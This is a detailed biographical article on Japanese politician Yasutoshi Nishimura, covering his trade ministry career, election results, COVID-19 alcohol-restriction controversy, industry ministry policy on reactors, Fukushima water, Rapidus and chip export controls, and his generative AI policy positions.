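# Yasutoshi Nishimura: from trade ministry official to Japan's industry minister

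## Trade official, legislator and COVID-19 minister, 1985–2021

Yasutoshi Nishimura (西村康稔, born 15 October 1962) is a Japanese politician who heads the election strategy committee of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed Japan for most of the period since 1955. He represents Hyogo 9th district, which includes the city of Akashi and Awaji Island, in the lower house of parliament. LDP president Sanae Takaichi reappointed him as election chief on 16 September 2026. The Kobe daily 神戸新聞 (2026) reported in *自民党新執行部発足 西村氏、選対委員長に再任 統一選「候補見極め」* that Takaichi had told him to handle the following spring's nationwide local elections properly. Nishimura had earlier been a trade ministry official, the minister in charge of Japan's COVID-19 response, and industry minister from August 2022 until December 2023, when he resigned over his faction's fundraising money.

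Japan's parliament, the Diet, consists of the House of Representatives, which is the lower house, and the House of Councillors. If they disagree on who should be prime minister, the lower house's choice prevails, so the job usually goes to the leader of the largest party there. Since 1955 that has mostly been the president of the LDP. The Japan Times (2009) described the party's hold on power as "nearly unbroken" until the general election of August 2009. Much of the competition for office has therefore been among the LDP's factions, organised groups of legislators that raised money and bargained for posts for their members. Nishimura belonged to the Abe faction, which was named after former prime minister Shinzo Abe and was the largest in the party by 2023.

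### From the trade ministry to the Diet

Nishimura graduated in law from the University of Tokyo in March 1985 and joined the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) the next month. In May 1992, while still employed by the ministry, he earned a degree from the University of Maryland's Graduate School of Public Affairs. His own *Profile* (2012) also lists a secondment in Ishikawa Prefecture in 1995. The last ministry post in the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's official biography, *NISHIMURA Yasutoshi*, is a directorship in the Environmental Protection and Industrial Location Bureau from April 1999.

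Nishimura later ran the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), but he never worked there as an official. He had been an official at its predecessor, MITI, which METI replaced in January 2001 in a general reorganisation of the central government. The Diet had passed METI's founding law in 1999. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *経済産業省の任務* (2001), a note on the new ministry's duties, the law gave METI two tasks: developing the economy and industry, and securing a stable and efficient supply of minerals and energy. Nishimura's biographies don't give the date he left MITI, but it must fall between April 1999 and the general election of June 2000, at least six months before METI opened. He stood in that election, and Japanese election law does not let serving national officials keep their jobs while running for the Diet.

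He lost that first election, standing as an independent in Hyogo 9th and finishing 5,489 votes behind Ichizo Miyamoto, the LDP incumbent. Three years later he ran again as an independent and entered the Diet by beating Miyamoto by more than 21,000 votes. (The official biography mistakenly dates this win to July 2003. The prime minister dissolved the house on 10 October and the country voted on 9 November, according to 加西市's *衆議院議員総選挙*, the election record of Kasai, a city in the same prefecture.) Nishimura stood as the LDP's candidate at the next election, in 2005, and made his career in the party.

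| Election | Nishimura stood as | Votes | Share | Main opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 (lost) | Independent | 64,630 | 30.7% | Ichizo Miyamoto, LDP, 33.3% |
| 2003 | Independent | 86,631 | 40.8% | Ichizo Miyamoto, LDP, 30.8% |
| 2005 | LDP | 136,605 | 58.3% | Mitsunari Hatanaka, Democratic, 26.3% |
| 2009 | LDP | 137,190 | 60.7% | Ichizo Miyamoto, People's New Party, 34.0% |
| 2012 | LDP | 120,590 | 59.4% | Shunji Tani, Restoration, 22.2% |
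| 2014 | LDP | 126,491 | 74.8% | Michiyo Shinmachi, Communist, 25.2% |
| 2017 | LDP | 122,026 | 69.6% | Yasushi Kawato, Kibo no To, 17.6% |
| 2021 | LDP | 141,973 | 76.3% | Yukari Fukuhara, Communist, 23.7% |

The LDP lost power in August 2009 in the worst defeat in its history, but Nishimura's share of the vote rose.

### The 2009 leadership race and the posts under Abe

A month later, Nishimura ran for president of the diminished LDP after Prime Minister Taro Aso resigned from the post. Candidates needed the backing of at least twenty LDP legislators, and three obtained it: Sadakazu Tanigaki, a 64-year-old former finance minister, and Taro Kono and Nishimura, both 46. The Japan Times' *LDP presidential campaign kicks off* described the contest as a generational battle of sorts among candidates from different factions. Tanigaki won on 28 September with 300 of the 498 votes, to Kono's 144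 and Nishimura's 54.

Nishimura was an also-ran overall, but after six years in the Diet he had some support among his fellow legislators and almost none in the wider party. Ordinary party members held 300 of the votes, and LDP legislators held the rest. Nishimura came second among the legislators, with 43 votes to 35 for Kono, the other younger candidate. He won only 11 of the members' votes, while Kono won 109.

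Nishimura set out his economic views at the time in *小泉構造改革についての評価と地域再生策について*, a paper on his website, yasutoshi.jp, about the reforms of Junichiro Koizumi, prime minister from 2001 to 2006, and how to revive the regions. He praised the quick disposal of the banks' bad loans and the privatisation of the highway corporations and the post office. He argued that private managers would make better use of the roughly ¥200 trillion in postal savings, and noted that the privatised business had just paid about ¥420 billion in tax, its first ever. He wanted bolder deregulation in finance and IT. But outside the big cities, he wrote, deregulation and budget cuts had gone too far, with work disappearing, medical costs rising and local communities starting to break down. It is hard to tell from one paper how much of this was conviction and how much was positioning for a party that had just lost rural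 support, though representing Awaji gave him his own reasons to hold both views.

Nishimura had already held one junior government post, as parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs from August 2008. While the LDP was in opposition, he became a deputy chair of its policy council and later shadow finance minister. When Abe led the party back into government in December 2012, Nishimura became a senior vice-minister in the Cabinet Office, the rank directly below a minister. The World Economic Forum's *Nishimura Yasutoshi* lists economic revitalisation among his duties in that post. From August 2017 he was a deputy chief cabinet secretary, helping the chief cabinet secretary coordinate the ministries for the prime minister. He entered the cabinet in September 2019 as minister for economic and fiscal policy. The job also covered economic revitalisation, social security reform and the Trans-Pacific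 Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries.

Although nothing in that list concerned public health, Abe put Nishimura in charge of the COVID-19 response in March 2020. This made him responsible for both reviving the economy and the rules that shut parts of it down. Yoshihide Suga kept him in the role after succeeding Abe that September.

### What the special measures law allowed

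The rules came from the Act on Special Measures against Novel Influenza, a 2012 law that the Diet extended to COVID-19 in March 2020. Under Article 18, the national government adopted a basic policy setting out the kinds of restriction it wanted. Under Article 32, it could declare a state of emergency for named areas and a fixed period. But the restrictions had to come from the prefectural governors, who could ask businesses to close or cut their hours under Article 45(2).

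In a typical notice, covering 23 May to 11 July 2021, Okinawa's governor used Article 45(2) to ask restaurants and bars that served alcohol or offered karaoke to close unless they stopped doing both. As minister, Nishimura shaped the national policy and negotiated with governors over how to apply it, but he had no power to close bars himself.

For the first year, governors had little power to enforce closures either. If an operator ignored a request, a governor could issue a formal instruction and publish the name of the business, but the law set no penalty for refusal. Closures in 2020 therefore depended on persuasion, money and the embarrassment of being named.

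On 14 July 2020, Nishimura told reporters that host clubs and similar nightlife venues around Tokyo were ignoring infection-control guidelines and that it was time to issue closure requests under the law (Jiji Press, *対策未実施なら休業要請 首都圏の接待伴う飲食店*, 2020). He also urged customers to stay away from such venues. Two weeks later, his COVID-19 office told the prefectures that an analysis of infection clusters had found that some venues were not following their trade associations' guidelines (内閣官房, *飲食店等におけるクラスター発生防止に向けた総合的取組について（依頼）*, 2020). The government therefore knew a year before July 2021 that some bars would not comply with its requests, and it responded by making more formal requests.

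In February 2021 the Diet added penalties. If an operator refused a governor's request, the governor could now issue an order, and an operator who defied it faced a fine. The government had proposed up to a year in prison, or a fine of up to ¥1 million, for infected people who refused to go to hospital, but it dropped the prison terms and accepted lower penalties for both patients and restaurants, according to Kazinform's *Japan scraps plan to criminalize disobedient COVID-19 patients*. Suga maintained that even the reduced penalties would make the response more effective.

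The fine for a bar or restaurant was ¥300,000. Movendi International, a temperance organisation that tracked the alcohol restrictions, put the subsidy for businesses that complied at ¥40,000 to ¥200,000 a day, depending on size. The fine therefore equalled seven and a half days of subsidy for the smallest businesses and a day and a half for the largest. A bar that stayed open while its neighbours were closed could plausibly earn back the fine. Global-Dining, a large Tokyo restaurant chain, also challenged the new powers by suing the metropolitan government over the restrictions.

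### July 2021

Government policy centred on alcohol in the spring of 2021. When the government placed Tokyo, Kyoto, Osaka and Hyogo under a state of emergency in April, its basic policy called for closure requests to places that served alcohol. This also hurt alcohol sellers, and on 30 April the National Tax Agency, which oversees the alcohol trade, wrote to the prefectures about help for them. That notice, 国税庁's *飲食店等に対する休業要請に伴い影響を受ける酒類販売業者等への「新型コロナウイルス感染症対応地方創生臨時交付金」の活用について* (2021), includes a warning that the effect on their business could be severe. An aid scheme for the sellers followed in May. On 11 June officials in the Cabinet Office and in Nishimura's COVID-19 office issued a supplement to it, 内閣府's *新型コロナウイルス感染症対応地方創生臨時交付金における「協力要請推進枠」の取扱いの変更等について（酒類販売事業者に対する支援の補足）* (2021), which included a passage on dealings with restaurants that refused to stop serving alcohol. The idea of reaching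 defiant restaurants through their suppliers was therefore circulating a month before anybody objected to it.

On 8 July the government decided on a fourth state of emergency for Tokyo, from 12 July to 22 August, covering the Olympic Games. At a press conference that evening, Nishimura outlined measures against restaurants that kept serving alcohol, according to Jiji Press' *酒停止「広告扱いで留意を」 西村担当相、メディアにも圧力?* (2021). The government would share information about these restaurants with financial institutions and have the institutions press them to comply. It would also ask alcohol sellers to stop trading with them, and was considering asking media companies to take a restaurant's compliance into account when handling advertising.

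The government's approach to banks and wholesalers had a weak legal basis. It presented the approach as a request for cooperation in getting restaurants to comply with closure requests made under the special measures law. But Article 45 of that law covers the people who run the premises, not their banks or suppliers. A request for cooperation needs no statute if the recipient is free to refuse, but banks may not have felt free to refuse the government that supervises them, nor wholesalers a government whose tax agency oversees their trade. Kengo Sakurada, head of the Japan Association of Corporate Executives, objected to the lack of a legal basis, as Kwon reported in *Japan's Fluctuating COVID-19 Measures and Backlash Against Suga Administration*.

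The government withdrew the bank plan first. Critics accused it of using lenders to put pressure on businesses, and it announced the retraction on 9 July, one day after Nishimura had spoken, according to Lokmat Times' *Japan to retract policy regarding alcohol-serving in restaurants* (2021). The plan also called for banks to press some of the same borrowers they had been asked to support. In March the financial regulator had written to ask banks to keep restaurants and hotels supplied with cash, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Cash Flow Support for Companies Including Those Providing Accommodation and Eating* (2021).

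The request to wholesalers stood for five days, until 13 July, although some accounts say the whole package collapsed overnight. By then Nishimura faced calls to quit, according to a headline collected under The Japan Times' *Yasutoshi Nishimura*. The advertising idea outlasted both halves of the package. In a lower house committee on 14 July, opposition members told Nishimura that the media were free to decide what to report, and demanded that he drop the idea. He replied that he had no intention of interfering with freedom of the press or of expression, and that he would think carefully about what could and could not be done. He did not withdraw the idea that day. Arab News reported in *Japan economy minister defends his job after lockdown criticism* (2021) that he also defended his position as minister, which he kept.

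All three measures were in the printed handout for the press conference, and the June notice had already dealt with restaurants that would not comply. The announcement was therefore more than a slip of the tongue, as Chief Cabinet Secretary Katsunobu Kato implied when he said he had told Nishimura to be more careful about what he said at press conferences. The Japan Times (2021) then reported that officials had floated the requests the week before at a meeting of a small group of ministers, with Suga present. On 14 July Suga apologised for the trouble but said that "the specific contents of the request have never been discussed", according to the official translation kept by "The World and Japan" Database as *Press Conference by the Prime Minister regarding Measures against the Novel Coronavirus* (2021). The two accounts are compatible if officials mentioned the idea but nobody examined it.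 An official gave Jiji Press a similar account, saying that the wish to do something about the growing number of violators was understandable, but the plan had hardly got beyond a passing thought. Nishimura bears responsibility for announcing it, but he shares responsibility with others for the failure to stop it beforehand.

The day after it dropped its request to alcohol wholesalers, the government loosened the conditions for financial aid to alcohol sellers in 内閣府's *新型コロナウイルス感染症対応地方創生臨時交付金における「協力要請推進枠」の取扱いの変更等について（酒類販売事業者に対する支援）* (2021). Sellers had needed a 50 per cent fall in monthly revenue, or 30 per cent where a prefecture chose to relax the rule. For July and August, a 15 per cent fall two months running could now be enough.

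Experts who spoke to The Japan Times (2021) later that month saw the episode as a sign of failings in the wider response. They argued that Japan, a year and a half into the pandemic, still had no adequate legal framework for one, so the government improvised, and that the reversal exposed the limits of governing by request. The record since the summer of 2020 supports the second point, but the first is more debatable. Suga had argued for the February amendment on the grounds that fines would give the requests some force, and by July governors could issue orders and impose fines. Nishimura's plan bypassed that power. The fines may have been too small and the procedure too slow to matter, which amounts to the experts' view, or the government may have had a lawful tool and lacked the patience to use it. The July affair is consistent with both readings, and it has no bearing on how many infections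 the closures prevented.

Nishimura's ability to persuade the public also depended on his own conduct. On 12 August he urged people to stay at home over the Obon holiday as the Delta variant spread across the country. The next day he visited Yasukuni, the Tokyo shrine that honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. He was the first member of Suga's cabinet to go.

He left the cabinet on 4 October 2021, when Fumio Kishida's government replaced Suga's. He had been the lead sponsor of Sanae Takaichi, who lost to Kishida in the party leadership contest. The July affair did him no visible harm in his constituency. In the general election at the end of October he won 76 per cent of the vote in Hyogo 9th, his best result, although his only opponent was a Communist. The LDP made him acting head of its election strategy body and chair of its own COVID-19 headquarters, and ten months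 later Kishida brought him back into the cabinet as industry minister.

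## Industry minister: energy, chips and export controls, 2022–2023

Nishimura became Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry on 10 August 2022 and served for sixteen months. The post gave him firmer powers than he had during the pandemic, when he had to rely on governors to act. METI subsidises industry, runs energy policy and licenses exports of sensitive goods. The Diet votes the money for subsidies, and the independent Nuclear Regulation Authority decides whether a reactor is safe to run, but the minister has more direct control over exports. According to METI's outline of its May 2023 export rule, companies need the minister's permission under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to export listed goods or technology, and a ministerial ordinance sets the technical specifications. The minister can amend that ordinance without a vote in the Diet.

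The Prime Minister's Office of Japan lists five further portfolios that came with the job. Two dealt with the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. One covered its economic effects, and the other covered the state corporation that funds compensation and controls the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO). Two more were industrial competitiveness and "green transformation" (GX), the government's plan to cut carbon emissions while reviving industry. The fifth was economic cooperation with Russia, which Abe had created in 2016 and Kishida kept after the invasion of Ukraine.

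### Reactors and decarbonisation

Kishida had already set the direction of nuclear policy when Nishimura took office. In July 2022, with fuel prices high and power short, Kishida said that up to nine reactors would run that winter. Nishimura said on taking office that he wanted more than ten back in operation. On 24 August Kishida went further, announcing that the government would aim to restart seven reactors in addition to the ten already restarted since the Fukushima accident, and would consider longer lifetimes and new reactor designs. Nishimura's ministry worked out the details, and he defended the resulting bills in the Diet. Two reactors, Takahama 1 and 2, restarted during his term, but both had cleared their safety review in 2016.

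The first of the two GX laws, which the Diet passed on 12 May 2023, let the government borrow ¥20 trillion over ten years through special bonds, in the hope of generating ¥150 trillion of public and private investment. The government will repay the bonds with a levy on fossil-fuel importers from fiscal 2028 and sales of emission permits to power companies from fiscal 2033. Environmental groups objected that these charges would come too late and be too low to change much before 2030. The government answered that companies needed time to invest before carbon became expensive.

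Nishimura had explained some of the planned spending a month earlier, in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He wanted to use the bonds to speed up work on perovskite solar cells, which are light and flexible enough to fix to walls. He aimed to have them in use before 2030. For hydrogen, the government was considering a target of 12 million tonnes a year by 2040, four times its target for 2030, and ¥15 trillion of public and private investment over fifteen years.

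The second law, passed on 31 May, changed how Japan counts a reactor's age. Reactors could previously run for forty years, with one extension of up to twenty. The new law kept the sixty-year limit but let operators exclude time lost to safety reviews, court injunctions and similar stoppages. A reactor that stood idle for ten years for such reasons could run until seventy years after it first started. The law also let the METI minister decide on extensions, and the regulator would inspect reactors after thirty years and at least every ten years after that.

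One of the regulator's five commissioners, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, voted against the change in February 2023. He argued that no new scientific or technical finding justified it, and that the longer a strict review took, the older the reactor would be when it ran. Other opponents objected to giving the decision to the ministry that promotes nuclear power, because the reforms after 2011 were meant to separate promotion from regulation. Nishimura told the Diet that how long to use nuclear power was a question of energy policy, and that no reactor could run unless the regulator found it safe. His answer addressed the fear that METI could overrule the regulator, but not Ishiwatari's point about slow reviews.

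### Sakhalin-2

Sakhalin-2 is an oil and gas project in Russia's far east that supplied nearly a tenth of Japan's liquefied natural gas. The Japanese trading houses Mitsui and Mitsubishi owned 12.5 and 10 per cent of it. On 30 June 2022, when Shell was already withdrawing, Vladimir Putin ordered the project transferred to a new Russian company, and foreign shareholders had to decide whether to join.

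Kishida had said in March that Japan would not withdraw, and Nishimura maintained that position, saying in his first days in office that Japan would keep its interests. Both trading houses applied to join the new company, and Russia accepted them at the end of August. Critics said Japan was helping to fund the war. The government argued that if Japan withdrew, somebody else would get the stakes and Japan would have to buy replacement gas at much higher prices, so Russia might lose little.

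Japan did join other sanctions, including a ban on exporting cars worth more than ¥6 million to Russia, in line with a G7 agreement on luxury goods. In November 2022 a reporter asked Nishimura about cheaper used cars that might be reaching the front. He replied that METI could require a licence to export them if it had concrete information about military use, according to METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2022).

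### The water at Fukushima

TEPCO had been storing contaminated water from the wrecked Fukushima reactors in more than a thousand tanks. Its treatment system removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen, so the plan was to dilute the treated water heavily and release it into the sea over several decades. Suga's cabinet, which included Nishimura, had approved the release in April 2021. As industry minister, he had to prepare for it and win over local fishers.

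Around the time the government was setting the date for releasing the water, Nishimura went to Fukushima every weekend to meet fishermen's representatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Japanese Side] Nishimura Keisansho in Charge of Persuading Fukushima Fishermen*. The fishermen feared that buyers would shun their catch whatever the measurements showed. In 2015, the government and TEPCO had also promised them in writing not to dispose of the water without the understanding of those concerned. On 21 August 2023, the head of the national fisheries federation told Kishida, with Nishimura present, that the federation still opposed the release.

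The release began three days later. On safety, the government relied on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had concluded in July that the plan met international standards and would have a negligible radiological effect. The government also set up funds worth ¥80 billion to cover reputational damage and keep fishing businesses going. On the promise, it said it had gained a certain degree of understanding. This was a generous reading of a meeting at which the federation had restated its opposition, though it also said its members now understood the safety case better. Nobody had defined "understanding" in 2015, and the government judged for itself whether it had met the condition.

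Neighbouring countries objected too. At a press conference on 25 April 2023, Nishimura had called South Korea's response to the release, along with its restrictions on Japanese food, a "cause for concern" in otherwise improving relations, according to METI's transcript. China went furthest, banning all Japanese seafood on the day the release began.

### State money for Rapidus

Rapidus is a company set up to make 2-nanometre chips, which are far more advanced than anything Japanese factories could produce at the time. Its founders incorporated it on the day Nishimura took office, a few weeks after Japan and the United States had agreed to research such chips together. He inherited the project, but he announced its first two public grants.

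The first, on 11 November 2022, was ¥70 billion for research and development. The second, on 25 April 2023, was ¥260 billion for the year's work, including foundations for a factory at Chitose in Hokkaido and joint development with the American company IBM and the Belgian research institute imec. Toyota, Sony and six other companies had invested ¥7.3 billion at the start (The Japan Times, 2023), so the state had now committed about 45 times as much as the shareholders. METI approved the company's plan each year. The money then went through a state research agency, the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization, under a programme for commissioned research, according to a company statement on Design & Reuse.

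Nishimura argued that advanced chips would be needed for AI, quantum computing and decarbonisation, and that competition between the US and China had made supply a matter of economic security. On 14 February 2023, according to METI's transcript, he said that Japan's share of the world chip market had fallen from 50 per cent to about 10 per cent. He blamed companies for developing everything in-house and spreading their talent too thinly, and the government for holding back from supporting large investments because Washington disliked Japanese industrial policy. This time, he argued, Japan would spend heavily and work with American and European partners. The government had put ¥1.3 trillion for chips in a supplementary budget, including money for factories making less advanced ones. METI had separate subsidies for AI computing.

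The weak point of the Rapidus project was its eventual cost. The company estimated that it needed ¥5 trillion to reach mass production in 2027. When a reporter asked in April 2023 whether the state would have to keep paying, Nishimura said that it would give further support as necessary, with outside experts checking progress, but he set no limit on the amount.

Nishimura's successors gave Rapidus far more money. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* put cumulative support at up to ¥2.454 trillion in April 2026, and another ¥150 billion in June took it to ¥2.6 trillion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). The ¥330 billion from Nishimura's term is about an eighth of that. The state has also become a shareholder. In November 2025 METI decided to buy ¥100 billion of shares, which would make the government the largest shareholder, with a "golden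 share" that lets it veto key decisions such as the appointment of directors, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). The ministry now wants to invest a further ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, partly to make it easier for commercial banks to lend, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

Rapidus had not begun commercial production by early December 2026. It had a prototype, but James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, found in July that no customer had committed to a volume order. In November Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, described trouble turning working transistors into working memory cells, which processors need in large numbers. On 3 December the company said it would not start making some of its most advanced chips until the year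 ending March 2029 or later, because progress in AI had raised customers' requirements (凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026)). Other chips are still due by March 2028.

The delayed chips are the high-performance ones for AI data centres, from which Rapidus had expected large orders, according to Global Times' *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). The versions for cars and robots remain on schedule. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, was already producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple by the summer of 2026. Rapidus may still become a useful second supplier, but the delay affects one of the main uses Nishimura gave for the money.

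### The 23 types of chipmaking equipment

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. It then lobbied Japan and the Netherlands to join the restrictions, because their companies make equipment that Chinese factories could not easily replace. News outlets reported at the end of January 2023 that both had agreed. On 14 February a reporter told Nishimura that China accounted for 33 per cent of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales, and asked whether joining the American strategy would damage Japan's interests. Nishimura said that Japan had made no decision on tighter controls.

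METI published a draft rule on 31 March. It issued the final version on 23 May, and the rule took effect on 23 July. The 23 additions to the control list were:

| Stage of chipmaking | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that remove impurities in a vacuum |
| Deposition (laying down thin films) | 11 | Machines that deposit cobalt or tungsten |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Machines that remove gaps inside a film |
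| Lithography (printing circuit patterns) | 4 | Immersion lithography machines |
| Etching (removing material) | 3 | Machines for three-dimensional chip structures |
| Inspection | 1 | Testers for the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography |

The controls also covered software for using most of this equipment and the technology needed to design or build it.

The rule applied to every destination, but exporters faced different paperwork depending on where they were selling. For 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, they could use a bulk licence, which covers repeated shipments. For about 160 others, China among them, they needed an individual licence for each export. These figures come from CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by a Japanese export-control research centre. (Taipei Times (2023) reported that Taiwan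 and Singapore would need no licence at all, which seems to be a loose description of the bulk licence.)

Japan's list differed from the American one. CISTEC compared the deposition equipment on the two lists and found that one Japanese item covered at least 95 per cent of the corresponding US entry. The other ten Japanese deposition items were outside that entry. The Japanese rule also did not name any country, unlike the US rule, which named China.

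Nishimura relied on that last difference when reporters asked whether China was the target. He said that the rule applied to all regions, that Japan had decided on it independently of the United States, and that it was not a ban, because METI would allow exports that carried no risk of military use. This was an accurate description of the rule's text. But the rule followed months of US lobbying, and China was by far the most important market for which exporters needed individual licences. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) described Japan as aligning itself with Washington, and its headline said that the ministry had exports to China in mind. Nishimura's wording probably served a diplomatic purpose, since the first visit to Beijing by a Japanese foreign minister in more than three years was about to take place.

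China warned against turning trade into a weapon on the day the draft appeared, according to SpaceDaily's *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment* (2023). When METI issued the final rule, China's commerce ministry called it "an abuse" of export controls and a serious departure from free trade rules, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The ministry also urged Japan to drop the rule at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). On 3 July China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences from August. Many analysts saw this as a response to the American, Dutch and Japanese controls, but the Chinese government said, much as Nishimura had said of Japan's controls, that the measure was not aimed at any particular country.

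Nishimura had also predicted that the effect on Japanese companies would be limited. About ten firms, including Tokyo Electron and Nikon, made the listed equipment. Sales to China rose after the rule took effect, and by early 2024 China was buying about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports, largely for older types of chip that the rule did not cover.

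## Generative AI: promotion at home and flexible rules in the G7

In April and May 2023, while METI was finalising its export rule on chipmaking equipment, Nishimura set out his views on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and by April Japanese ministries and city halls were trying it. A project team in Nishimura's party, the LDP, had already called for a new national AI strategy in a draft dated 30 March, 自民党's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023).

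### ChatGPT and the Diet

On 11 April Nishimura proposed using ChatGPT to help draft ministers' answers to questions in the Diet, if the government could resolve concerns about confidentiality. Officials write these answers, often overnight. Ten days later he toned the idea down, saying AI could be a powerful tool but humans had to come up with the final answers, according to The Japan News' *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023).

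Critics worried more about AI's effect on democracy than about leaks. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University, warned that AI could in effect take over legislative power. Shinji Hirai, the governor of Tottori, had barred prefectural employees from using ChatGPT, and said that turning machine-generated words into answers and policy would mean abandoning democracy. In March an opposition legislator, Kazuma Nakatani, had used ChatGPT to write both a question for Kishida and the answer, then claimed that its answer was more sincere than the prime minister's. Nishimura insisted on a human check, but that meets this objection only if somebody has time to do more than approve a fluent draft, and officials were already short of time.

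A government team under Hideki Murai, an assistant to Kishida, soon agreed to bar chatbots from handling confidential information, Jiji Press reported. Three years later the government decided to do roughly what Nishimura had proposed. In April 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, told an upper house committee that the government would use AI to help draft Diet answers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. In fiscal 2024, 5,121 central government employees worked more than 100 hours of overtime in a month, and preparing these answers was one of the main reasons.

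### Agile governance and the Takasaki meeting

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023, and its digital and tech ministers were due to meet at Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo, at the end of April. On 21 April a reporter asked Nishimura about the risks of generative AI. He named privacy breaches, copyright infringement and leaks of confidential information. According to METI's transcript, he wanted a flexible approach to rules that drew on private-sector knowledge, "rather than uniformly imposing prior controls".

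Under what the Japanese government calls agile governance, companies help draw up the rules, and the government revises them as the technology changes. On 28 April Nishimura said that Japan hoped the G7 would agree to this approach, Taipei Times reported. The same day he attended a conference in nearby Shibukawa that his ministry, METI, had organised with the World Economic Forum. A task force of experts and industry representatives from G7 countries recommended the same approach there, and Nishimura cited its proposal to his fellow ministers the next day.

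Nishimura co-chaired the Takasaki meeting with two other Japanese ministers, Takeaki Matsumoto (internal affairs and communications) and Taro Kono (digital), according to *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, an account by Matsumoto's ministry, MIC. The six topics included "responsible AI and AI governance" and, as a separate item, "emerging and disruptive technologies". Nishimura spoke in the session on emerging technologies, according to METI's *“G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma” Held* (2023). His deputy, Fusae Ota, joined the discussions on cross-border data and those with the guest countries. METI's account does not place either of them in the session on responsible AI, although one participant said every minister at the meeting talked about AI.

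In his session Nishimura proposed four subjects:

- making core digital infrastructure secure and compatible across borders
- governance that is friendly to innovation
- digital technology and the green transition
- the metaverse and digital authentication

The G7 ministers agreed on five principles for introducing new technologies: the rule of law, proper procedure, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of opportunities for innovation. METI calls these the "five principles of agile governance", but none concerns speed, revision or the role of industry. A government could accept all five and still pass a strict AI law, as the EU later did.

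The harder argument was over AI rules. Drafts from mid-April included a policy of aiming for consistent AI rules across the G7, and negotiators also considered a phrase about assessing AI models under common standards. Europe strongly resisted the policy, and neither passage survived, according to Asia News Network (2023). Europe wanted tougher regulation than Japan did, and the EU was already writing its AI Act. Consistency with Japan and the United States might have forced it to settle for weaker rules. At Japan's initiative, the declaration referred instead to "interoperability", which means keeping different national systems compatible enough for companies to work under several of them.

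France was slightly closer to Japan's position than the EU institutions were. Its digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, opposed a pause in AI development and promised exceptions for small developers, but he also said that democracies had to set guardrails and expected to apply the EU's law. Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission wanted political agreement on that law within the year, including compulsory labels for AI-generated images and music. All the ministers could sign a declaration calling for "risk-based" regulation because it also allowed policy instruments to vary between members.

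Three weeks later the G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, told the relevant ministers to start the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI covering governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation.

### The case for Japanese models

The AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts, first met on 11 May, between the two G7 meetings, with Kishida present. Nishimura sent a deputy, Shinichi Nakatani, and a written statement. His absence probably means little, because the meeting lasted only forty minutes and all the ministers submitted their remarks in writing. The statement, his fullest text on AI, is in the council's minutes, 内閣府's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

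Nishimura began with the five principles and the benefits of using AI. He then argued that Japan also had to develop large language models, the systems underneath chatbots, and other basic models for images and robotics, so that it could take proper account of the risks and keep producing innovations. He wrote that the Japanese had the creativity to build AI as well as to use it, and that several companies wanted to try. The state's job was to supply the processors and data centres needed to train and run models. METI would start by using the previous year's supplementary budget to expand a public supercomputer and support private ones. It would also look for ways to help young developers and to encourage AI in fields where Japan was strong or the public interest was high.

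Nishimura asserted a link between home-grown models and risk, which one of the experts explained by arguing that many problems become clear only to people who build such systems, and that a country without its own models would have to write safety standards by observing a black box. The same expert wanted Japan to build a model at least as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Another made an economic case, noting that Japan had a ¥4.7 trillion deficit in information-related trade and that cloud services alone could bring it to nearly ¥10 trillion by 2030. A third raised a serious problem for the kind of programme Nishimura had in mind, warning that if the state planned a project now, found the budget and then started work, the field would look quite different a year or two later.

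The next day a reporter asked him what international AI rules would mean for industry. He spoke mostly about the need for "revolutionary innovation" and said METI would work out the details.

### Where the money went

METI had begun supporting computing infrastructure before the council met. On 14 April, Nishimura announced a subsidy to give companies and students access to a quantum computer at the University of Tokyo, calling computing infrastructure extremely important for competitiveness and economic security, according to METI. Support for AI computing began in June.

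| Date in 2023 | Recipient | State support | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | University of Tokyo | About ¥4.2 billion | Access to a quantum computer |
| 16 June | Sakura Internet | Up to about ¥6.8 billion | Cloud computing for AI |
| 7 July | SoftBank | About ¥5.3 billion | A supercomputer for AI |
| 29 August | At least one model developer | 10–25% of a public supercomputer's capacity | Training large language models |
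| 10 November | Model developers | Part or all of their computing costs | Training on rented cloud computers |

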